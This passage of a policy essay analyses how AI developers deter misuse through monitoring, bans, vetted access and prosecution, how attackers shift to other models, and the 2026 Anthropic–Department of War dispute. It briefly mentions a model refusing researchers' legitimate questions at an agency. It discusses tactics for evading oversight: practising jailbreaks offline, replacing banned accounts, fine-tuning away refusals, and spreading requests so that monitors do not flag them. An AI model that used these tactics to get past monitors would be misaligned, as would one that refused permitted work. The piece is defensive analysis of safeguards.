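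Monitoring can also do better than the formula suggests if it accumulates evidence across attempts. Suppose the risk of being caught starts at 0.01 per cent and rises by 0.01 percentage points with each attempt, reaching 3 per cent on the 300th. Only about 1 per cent of attackers would then complete all 300 attempts unnoticed. To accumulate evidence this way, the developer must keep records and link the attempts to one person.

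Attackers can avoid much of the risk by practising on other models. Someone who develops a jailbreak on an open-weight model on his own computer risks being caught only when he tries it on the guarded model. If that takes ten attempts, he has a 90 per cent chance of remaining unnoticed. Someone who copies a working jailbreak from a forum may need only one attempt, so he takes far less risk than the person who found it.

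The formula also assumes that detection ends the attack. But an attacker who can open a new account can continue where he left off, using what he has already learned. Over 300 attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of detection, he loses three accounts on average. At $20 per account, that adds $60 to the cost of the jailbreak. The one-in-twenty figure is therefore relevant only if detection stops the attacker as well as closing his account.

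### Can monitoring make up for weak refusals?

If detection stops the person, a developer might be able to prevent catastrophic misuse even of models that people can jailbreak, because an attacker has to evade monitoring on every request and is caught if he fails once. How well this works depends on the kind of harm, so the argument differs for bioterrorism and cybercrime.

For bioterrorism, the main concern is a small group without top experts, which would get stuck on practical problems without a model's help. Such a group would probably need many answers, perhaps hundreds or thousands. The developer could leave the most dangerous biology out of its main model's training and offer it only in a separate service. Customers would have to show a passport and pay a higher price, which would help cover the cost of supervising them. Several different AI monitors would check each exchange, and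 human experts would read the most suspicious ones. The developer would permanently ban anyone caught planning an attack or trying to jailbreak the model, and would report suspected terrorists to the police.

The monitors don't have to be very good. Suppose experts can read only the most suspicious 0.1 per cent of exchanges, and that a skilled attacker's request has just a 5 per cent chance of being among them. If he needs 100 answers, his chance of being caught before he finishes is

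1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4 per cent

For a service with 100,000 requests a day, the experts would have 100 exchanges to read. At 15 minutes each, that is 25 hours of work, enough to occupy three or four people for a day.

A developer could test such a system by having a red team of biologists and AI specialists try to make, say, 50 varied forbidden requests without being caught. If each request has a 5 per cent chance of detection, the system should catch the team 92 per cent of the time. This tests the argument more directly than counting how often the model refuses.

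Cybercrime differs from biology because many thousands of people already hack for a living. Unless a model is far better than they are, it adds to the danger mainly by making their work cheaper. The damage then grows with the number of requests answered, and no small set of answers is catastrophic. If each criminal request caused $1,000 of damage on average, a developer that wanted to limit the total to $100 million could let up to 100,000 through. It would need to catch and ban heavy users, but it could tolerate many more missed requests than in biology.

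On the other hand, a developer can't easily confine hacking skills to a separate service, because they overlap so much with ordinary programming. It also may not want to check every programmer's identity. It could instead estimate the total damage from the misuse it finds, and introduce identity checks if the estimate rose above a set limit.

The weakest point in the biological case is the number of answers an attacker needs. If each request has a 5 per cent chance of being detected, as before, the chance of finishing unnoticed falls steeply as that number rises.

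| Answers the attacker needs | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 30 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

Monitoring at this level would be nearly useless if one very good answer were enough, and that becomes more likely as models improve. The argument dates from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, when a user had to get help piece by piece, but a model that works as an agent can carry out many steps after a single request. If a model knew more than any human expert, governments and other well-funded attackers would also have a reason to target it, because they could no longer get the same help by hiring people.

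The risk also depends on how many people try. If 200 people tried, each with a 0.6 per cent chance of finishing, there would be about a 70 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. The developer could plan to close the service or tighten the checks once more than a few investigations were open, but this would work only if the investigations began before the successful attacker finished.

As with layers of filters, the argument also depends on the monitors not all missing the same disguise. Showing some of them only part of each exchange makes it harder to fool them all, but an attacker who succeeded could still ask all 100 questions.

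Punishment may also have little influence on terrorists. Trager and Zagorcheva's *Deterring Terrorism* lists the usual reasons for thinking that terrorists can't be deterred, including that they are "willing to die" and have no "return address" for retaliation. The argument for relying on monitoring still holds, because it depends on stopping the attack in time rather than on frightening the attacker. But a developer can't count on a large L to make up for slow detection.

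### Identity checks and vetted access

Checking a user's identity makes a ban harder to escape, because a banned person would need someone else's documents to come back. It also gives the police a name. To spread 17 suspicious requests over 17 accounts, an attacker would need 17 identities. The expected loss of $1 in the ransomware example was based on the attacker being able to replace his account for $20, which no longer holds with an identity check.

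In February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that offers stronger cyber capabilities in return for identity checks. Individuals doing security work could pass an automated identity check to face fewer safeguards, and a limited set of organisations could also use more permissive models. In April, OpenAI added further tiers for people willing to authenticate themselves as defenders. Those in the highest tiers get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with extra training for cybersecurity.

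Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic limits Claude Mythos 5 to partners it has chosen.

A verified account is also worth stealing. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members must pass a government ID check and, since 1 September, log in with a passkey held on a physical device. Members who don't comply revert to ordinary access. The device makes it much harder to use a stolen account remotely or share one among a group. It doesn't protect the keys that a company's software uses to reach a model, and the political hacker in Anthropic's threat report had stolen keys of this kind.

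*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a more general system. A classifier would assign each answer to a risk category, such as advanced virology, and the system would show it only to users with the credentials for that category. Most answers would require no credentials. Answers on advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require proof that the user belonged to a recognised institution. The system would still refuse clearly harmful requests from any user.

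Filters alone can't distinguish a hired tester from a criminal who sends the same request, but an institution's confirmation that someone works there is hard to fake. Requiring credentials for every advanced technical answer would also obstruct people who split a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions.

Wybitul hasn't tested the idea, and acknowledges that it raises problems of privacy and unequal access. An independent researcher could lose access to answers that a university employee gets automatically. The title is also an overstatement, because credentials establish who a person is but not what they intend. Some of the scientists Anthropic banned in 2026 worked on national research programmes and could probably have proved an affiliation, but Anthropic was still unsure what their work was for.

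Vetted access also does little to deter people who never apply for it. Someone who wants ransomware can keep using an ordinary account and look for a jailbreak. The people who verify their identity are mostly those with legitimate work and a career to protect, whom the threat of punishment would deter anyway. Vetted access may help more indirectly, because once honest specialists have another way to get help, the developer can make the filters for anonymous users stricter without blocking as much legitimate work.

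### Lawsuits and prosecutions

To sue a user for breach of contract, a developer has to find the user and win in a court that has authority over them. The suit may not be worth the money, because an individual who misused a $20 subscription may be unable to pay even the developer's legal costs. Suing makes more sense against a company that resells access or builds a business on misuse, since it has assets and often a registered address. The threat of a lawsuit is weakest against people abroad who use false names.

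Criminal prosecution can impose a much larger loss, but only if the conduct was already a crime. The charge in the Florida case carries up to 15 years in prison and does not depend on whether the woman broke Anthropic's usage policy. Someone who jailbreaks a model to get a legal answer that the policy forbids risks little more than a ban.

If Nagin's findings apply here, the possible sentence deters people less than the expectation of being caught. One prosecution with a 15-year maximum might deter fewer people than a modest penalty that reliably followed misuse. Developers can't make punishment reliable on their own, because police and prosecutors decide which cases to pursue. A state-sponsored group such as GTG-1002 can also operate from a country that is unlikely to arrest its members.

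Publicity also affects deterrence, because a prosecution can't discourage people who never hear of it. But innocent users hear of it too, and some may stop asking for help with violent or suicidal thoughts for fear of a police visit. The condition for misuse leaves out this harm because it falls on people other than the misuser.

### Moving to another model

So far, the man who wants ransomware has had to choose between attacking one guarded model and giving up. In reality he can compare several models and pick the one with the highest net gain:

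net gain = s·B − C − d·L

He gives up only if none of them offers a positive one. Suppose an open-weight model is less capable, so his chance of success falls from 20 to 10 per cent, and that he has to spend $500 to get it working without refusals.

| Option | Expected benefit | Effort | Expected loss from being caught | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded model, ban only | $4,000 | $1,400 | $1 | $2,599 |
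| Guarded model, risk of prosecution | $4,000 | $1,400 | $5,000 | −$2,400 |
| Open-weight model | $2,000 | $500 | $0 | $1,500 |

The police could also catch him through the attack, but that risk is much the same whichever model he uses, so the table leaves it out. He prefers the guarded model if its developer can only ban him, but switches to the open-weight one if using the guarded model could get him prosecuted. The developer has then deterred him from using its model and halved his chance of success, but the attack still takes place.

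Displacement on this scale reduces the value of safeguards but does not eliminate it. If a developer deters 100 people from misusing its model, and 60 of them move to a model on which they are half as likely to succeed while the rest give up, the harm falls by 70 per cent. If 95 moved to a model on which they were just as likely to succeed, it would fall by only 5 per cent.

Open-weight models are the hardest alternative to close off. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) removed nearly all refusals from an open-weight DeepSeek model by retraining it, and did the same to closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through the companies' own retraining services. They say a simple filter on the answers would have stopped the attack on the closed models. But nobody can impose a filter on a private copy or recall a model after its release. They advise developers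 to judge the danger of any such model as though it had no refusals.

Running a large open-weight model takes suitable hardware and some skill, or the money to rent both, so a casual user may not bother. A rival company's chatbot is easier to use, and FAR.AI's tests showed that it may be much less well guarded. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists stopped by one model's safeguards could "potentially shop around" for another. They measured how easily the models could be made to comply, but did not measure whether anyone switches between them.

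If attackers could switch models freely, extra safeguards on the best-guarded model would do little to reduce misuse, because attackers would already be using other models. Strengthening safeguards on the least-guarded model would help more, at least until another became the least guarded. This is a good argument for common minimum safeguards, such as those FAR.AI proposes. It also gives developers a reason to tell each other about people they have banned, as OpenAI did when its tip led Anthropic to a Kenyan influence campaign.

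A common minimum for closed models does not cover open-weight ones. Safeguards on a closed model can keep an ability from attackers only while no open-weight model has it, so their value depends on how far open models lag behind. The lag varies with the task. There was none for finding the flaws in Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5, which the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could also find. F5 concluded in August 2026 that open models were catching up with closed ones in capability but not in security. If open models will gain an ability in six months, strong safeguards on closed models can delay attackers' access to it by at most six months. That may be long enough for software companies to repair the flaws that the stronger model can find, but probably not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

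Legitimate customers may also switch to other models. A biology student who works on vaccines and keeps triggering a filter may pay more for a rival service with looser rules. Losing such customers gives a company a commercial reason to relax its safeguards, and the rival that gains them has little reason to tighten its own. Vetted access reduces this pressure if approval is quick. Rules that apply to every developer would reduce it further, though not for models that people can download.

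Studies of policing give some reason to doubt that displacement is always large. Nagin cites a review of nine evaluations of concentrated policing in high-crime areas. Seven found significant reductions in crime, and there was no evidence that much of the crime moved to the surrounding streets. Some evaluations found that crime fell there too. Many offenders seem to depend on a familiar place or a convenient opportunity, and do not look for another when it disappears.

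People who ask a chatbot for something forbidden on impulse may behave the same way. But a determined attacker can open an account with another company in minutes, which is much easier than moving a drug market to a new neighbourhood. The evaluations also covered only nearby areas, whereas every online model is equally easy to reach. Anthropic's cases include people who persisted, such as the operator of the platform that gave scientists hidden access to Claude.

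### Measuring deterrence among AI users

Nagin's evidence comes from streets, courts and prisons, and FAR.AI tested models but didn't study the people who attack them. Neither shows how many AI users give up because they fear a ban or prosecution. The companies' threat reports can't show this either, because they describe only people who tried. Detected misuse could fall because safeguards deter people, because attackers move to another model, or because they learn to avoid detection.

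A developer could measure part of the effect with an experiment like the one on unpaid fines. It could warn a random subset of users after a minor violation, then compare how often warned and unwarned users try again. Some warnings could emphasise the likelihood of detection and others the size of the penalty, to test whether certainty matters more than severity for AI users as well. The developer would have to exclude dangerous requests from the trial, so the results would apply mostly to casual users.

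Measuring displacement would require data from more than one company. If several developers compared scrambled identifiers of banned users, they could see how many appeared on another developer's service within a month of being banned. They would still miss anyone who changed identity or switched to an open-weight model on their own computer. Those people are probably the more capable attackers, so the count would understate displacement most among those who could do the most damage.

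## Can a developer enforce restrictions on a government customer?

A developer knows when its customer is a defence ministry, but the ministry's work is secret, so the developer may learn very little about how it uses the model. A ministry that dislikes a restriction can demand that the developer remove it, buy from another company, or punish the developer for insisting on it. In 2026 the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) did all three in a dispute with Anthropic.

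### The two uses that Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department had its own version, Claude Gov. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision.

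In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Department of War discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include those terms. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He objected to surveillance partly because he thought AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not rule them out. For example, a government can buy commercial records about its citizens instead of collecting the information itself, and a model can analyse far more of these records than human staff could.

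On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude suppliers who might compromise its systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security, even though the first treated it as a danger.

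Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it six months to do so. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Anthropic estimated that these measures, if left in place, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

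The two sides were arguing about whether the restrictions should exist, not about a breach of them. Anthropic couldn't have detected a breach directly, because it couldn't see the department's prompts.

### The government's case

Trump and Hegseth argued that an elected president and the law, not a technology company's executives, should decide how the armed forces fight. Legislators pass laws in public, courts interpret them, and voters can replace the people responsible, whereas a company can rewrite its usage policy alone and its managers are not elected. If every supplier added its own rules, officers would also have to check which model they were using to know what they were allowed to do with it.

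Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, objected in writing that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that the company's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role. Still, a commander has good reason not to want to call a supplier during an operation.

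Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over the military's lawful uses of it.

The government's argument is weaker on surveillance than on operations. The department's own lawyers are the first to decide what counts as lawful, and the department writes some of the rules, including its directive on autonomous weapons. When the work is secret, a court may never review the lawyers' decision. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The principle that elected officials should decide supports the department's right to accept that offer, but it doesn't explain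 why the department also had to stop its contractors from using Claude for unrelated work.

### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company challenged him in two courts. The law at issue in California concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the statute allows. She noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei saying they were "very close" to a deal. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

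The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. The majority held that the law doesn't require malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought it does.

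The two courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the Washington judges attributed the action to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public statements. This is the more worrying answer for other developers, because even if they avoid criticizing the government publicly, they still have to insist on a restriction to enforce it.

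The Washington ruling also makes it riskier to train refusals into a government's model. The court accepted that Claude's training could hamper operations even though Anthropic could not alter the model after delivery. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had since fixed the problem. At the hearing in May, one judge worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and another called it a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Their concern is fair, but it applies to every large language model, including those of Anthropic's competitors, because they all refuse inconsistently.

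Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticizes the ruling and questions how far its reasoning would extend. A logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection also limits what the military can do, and so does a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The California injunction remains in force, so Anthropic has won under one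 law and lost under the other.

Other parts of the government still want Anthropic's models. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic was offering its cybersecurity model Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's government cloud to American public-sector teams that first pass its verification programme. A developer with a model that agencies badly want can therefore set conditions for access, at least for defensive work.

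### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement covering classified systems with the department on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes excerpts from the agreement and lists what the company calls its red lines, which are bans on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

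The published contract language is narrower than the bans. It allows the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused. One clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The clause on other high-stakes decisions is limited in the same way.

OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so that later changes can't weaken the limits. In the published excerpts, only the weapons directive has a date, 25 January 2023. The other passages refer to "applicable law" or name a statute, and a court could read those passages to include later amendments. The unpublished parts of the contract may settle whether later amendments apply.

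An amendment on 2 March made the surveillance clause much clearer. It now bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons, including deliberate tracking with commercially bought personal data. Such tracking is lawful, so a promise only to obey the law would have allowed it. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. Because the clause uses the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", it is still unclear whether it covers a search for something else that turns up information about Americans. People outside the United States get no comparable protection.

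In July, OpenAI repeated that its contracts contain all three bans and said it supported legislation on the riskiest military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon had asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates", citing documents that Biddle's outlet, The Intercept, had sued to get. OpenAI replied that the phrase came from an early draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The Intercept pointed out that it had requested only final contracts and that nothing marked the document as a draft. The Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the final version, then later said it was a draft (Punto Informatico's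 *Il Pentagono vuole un modello più permissivo da OpenAI*). Outsiders can't check who is right without the full contract. Either way, the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals, and the documents didn't specify which kinds of request this covered.

### The means of enforcement compared

Anthropic had two clear bans but no technical way to enforce them. OpenAI says it controls the technology, but its terms are more qualified. The facts about Claude Gov come mostly from Anthropic's evidence. The government didn't rebut that evidence, even though it had good reason to try, because it had first claimed that Anthropic could interfere with the deployed model.

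| Means | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified deployment | Public basis for OpenAI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Banned both uses | All lawful purposes, with limits | Published excerpts |
| Trained refusals | Model tailored to government work | Only models with safety training | Company statement |
| Filters | Recorded risk scores that Anthropic couldn't see, and blocked nothing | OpenAI runs and updates them | Company statement |
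| Where the model runs | On systems that Anthropic couldn't enter | Only in the cloud | Company statement |
| Cleared staff | Anthropic only supplied the model | Engineers on site, safety researchers involved | Company statement |
| Termination | Anthropic couldn't shut the model down | OpenAI says it could end the contract after a breach | Company statement |

Cloud-only deployment matters most because a developer can't update its filters or stop the service once it has handed over a copy of the model. OpenAI also argues that its agreement rules out fully autonomous weapons in practice, because they would need a model on the device itself. That is plausible for drones, which have to keep working when an enemy jams their radio link. But cloud-only deployment doesn't prevent a model from helping people choose targets.

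Cleared staff could notice what a filter misses, such as a project whose purpose is only explained in a meeting. OpenAI hasn't said how many cleared staff it has, which requests they can see, or whether they can stop anything. These staff also work alongside the customer and depend on the government for their security clearances.

A contractor may not have the right to terminate a government contract, which seems like the strongest sanction. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government procurement law, has noted that contractors usually can't end a contract just because the government broke it, though some special types of agreement allow more. If OpenAI stopped the service and a court later found no breach, it might owe heavy damages, and that finding could depend on words such as "intentionally". The Washington ruling adds another risk, because the government could treat a threat to cut off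 a military system as proof that the supplier is unreliable.

### Why mass surveillance is harder to hide

Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, defended the agreement in a personal capacity. He argued that a terrorist may need only a few forbidden answers, while a government that wants to watch a whole population has to use the model over and over. If the safeguards block this, the government needs jailbreaks that keep working at a large scale without anyone noticing. The safeguards can therefore miss most individual requests and still expose the programme.

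Suppose a filter flags only one surveillance request in 10,000. A programme that sends a million requests will be flagged 100 times on average. If the flags are independent, the programme has almost no chance of avoiding every flag, while someone who sends ten requests has a 99.9 per cent chance.

The chance of a flag depends on the number of requests, not the number of people under surveillance. If each request covers the records of 1,000 people, a programme can cover a million people with only 1,000 requests and has a 90 per cent chance of producing no flag. The flags may also not be independent, since a programme would probably send the same kind of request each time.

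Barak's critics made four main objections. The first is that surveillance may look like ordinary data analysis. A request to match names with travel records could be part of a search for foreign spies or for people who attended a protest. Suppose the department sends 10 million requests, a million of them for surveillance, and the filter flags one in 10,000 of each kind. Of the 1,000 flags, 900 are false, and surveillance is no more common among the flagged requests than among the rest. Barak himself gave the similar example of an AI agent ordered to audit a taxpayer, which may have no way of knowing that someone chose the taxpayer for political reasons.

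The developer may also not see the records. In Claude Gov, for example, a filter can record risk scores without the developer seeing them. Many flags are useful only if investigators can compare them, which zero data retention would prevent. OpenAI says it can independently verify that the department respects the red lines, but it doesn't explain in its announcement which requests it can read or how long it keeps them.

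Another reply is that the department may be legally free to jailbreak the model. An ordinary user who does so breaks the terms of service, but the department breaks its contract only if the contract forbids bypassing the safeguards, and the published excerpts contain no such clause. Without one, the department could have its own specialists work on a jailbreak, and OpenAI would have no legal complaint even if it caught them. If the contract did include the clause, each attempt the filter flagged could become evidence of a breach, so the clause and the filter are each more useful when the developer has both.

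Finally, the department can go to another supplier or run an open-weight model itself. This is another case of displacement, and this customer has an enormous budget. Google has also updated its contract, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Reflection have signed similar deals, according to Punto Informatico. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports that the department added a version of Grok to its platform partly to avoid depending on one supplier. The department also moved quickly to replace Claude, and in September officials expected to have all classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

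Barak agreed that surveillance would need different measures from biology and cybersecurity, but thought OpenAI could test and improve them in the same way. He already knew about the problems of jailbreaks and missing records. He was glad that the deal didn't include the intelligence agencies, whose legitimate work is hardest to tell apart from surveillance. He said it was too soon to know whether the safeguards would be enough. One critic thought that if the department acted in bad faith, even a 50 per cent chance of OpenAI preventing mass surveillance would be optimistic. Neither Barak nor the critic had measurements on which to base their judgements.

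The argument about scale is sound but limited. A very large programme gives a watchful developer many chances to notice it, but to enforce its restrictions the developer has to see the requests, recognise their purpose and be willing to act against its customer. The public evidence that OpenAI can do the first two comes from OpenAI itself.

### Exposure as a deterrent

Fear of exposure may restrain officials even when the threat of losing their account would not, because exposure could damage their careers and reputations. They have the most to fear if they have broken the law. Breaking only a contract would probably lead to embarrassment and the loss of a supplier.

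The events of 2026 show several ways information can become public. Anthropic's lawsuit made emails between Amodei and Michael public and established that Anthropic couldn't monitor Claude Gov. The Intercept's lawsuit produced military contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Biddle 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Barak thought a legal fight over mass surveillance would be a good way to expose it.

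But contracts and emails only show what the two sides agreed to. Learning what officials typed into the model usually requires an insider. Employees with security clearances can take concerns to an inspector general or to the congressional intelligence committees, but they risk prosecution if they give classified material to a journalist. The public learned how far the NSA's surveillance went only when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its documents in 2013.

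AI could make such leaks rarer by reducing the number of people who know about a programme. In East Germany, one per cent of the population served as informants, in addition to the full-time staff of the secret police. If software does this work, fewer people are in a position to object and tell a reporter. Suppose that each person who knows about a programme has a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. A programme that employs 1,000 people then has a 63 per cent chance of being revealed within a year. If a model replaces all but 20 of them, the chance falls to 2 per cent. The developer's cleared staff would add a few people to those 20, and they would be among the few who know about the programme but don't work for the government.

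Secrecy also delays exposure. If Nagin's findings about crime apply to officials, the likelihood of a scandal will matter more to them than its severity. A leak that may come in ten years, or never, is a weak deterrent for an official who will leave office in three years.

Companies may also hesitate to speak out. Judge Lin concluded that the government had made a public example of Anthropic for its criticism. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned her court that the punishment would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI. The Washington judges saw no such retaliation, but an executive who reads both rulings may still prefer to raise a suspected breach in private.

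Congress has more power than journalists or companies because its committees can demand classified information and it can change the law. But it still depends on what the executive tells it. When Hegseth designated Anthropic, the law required him to notify several committees and allowed the designation only if milder measures weren't reasonably available. His letters to the committees didn't describe any milder measures he had considered.

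Barak and several of his critics agreed that Congress should restrict AI surveillance by statute. A statute would bind the department whichever company's model it used, including an open-weight model on its own servers. It would also address the government's objection that private companies shouldn't set the limits. Enforcing the statute would still require someone to detect when officials violated it.
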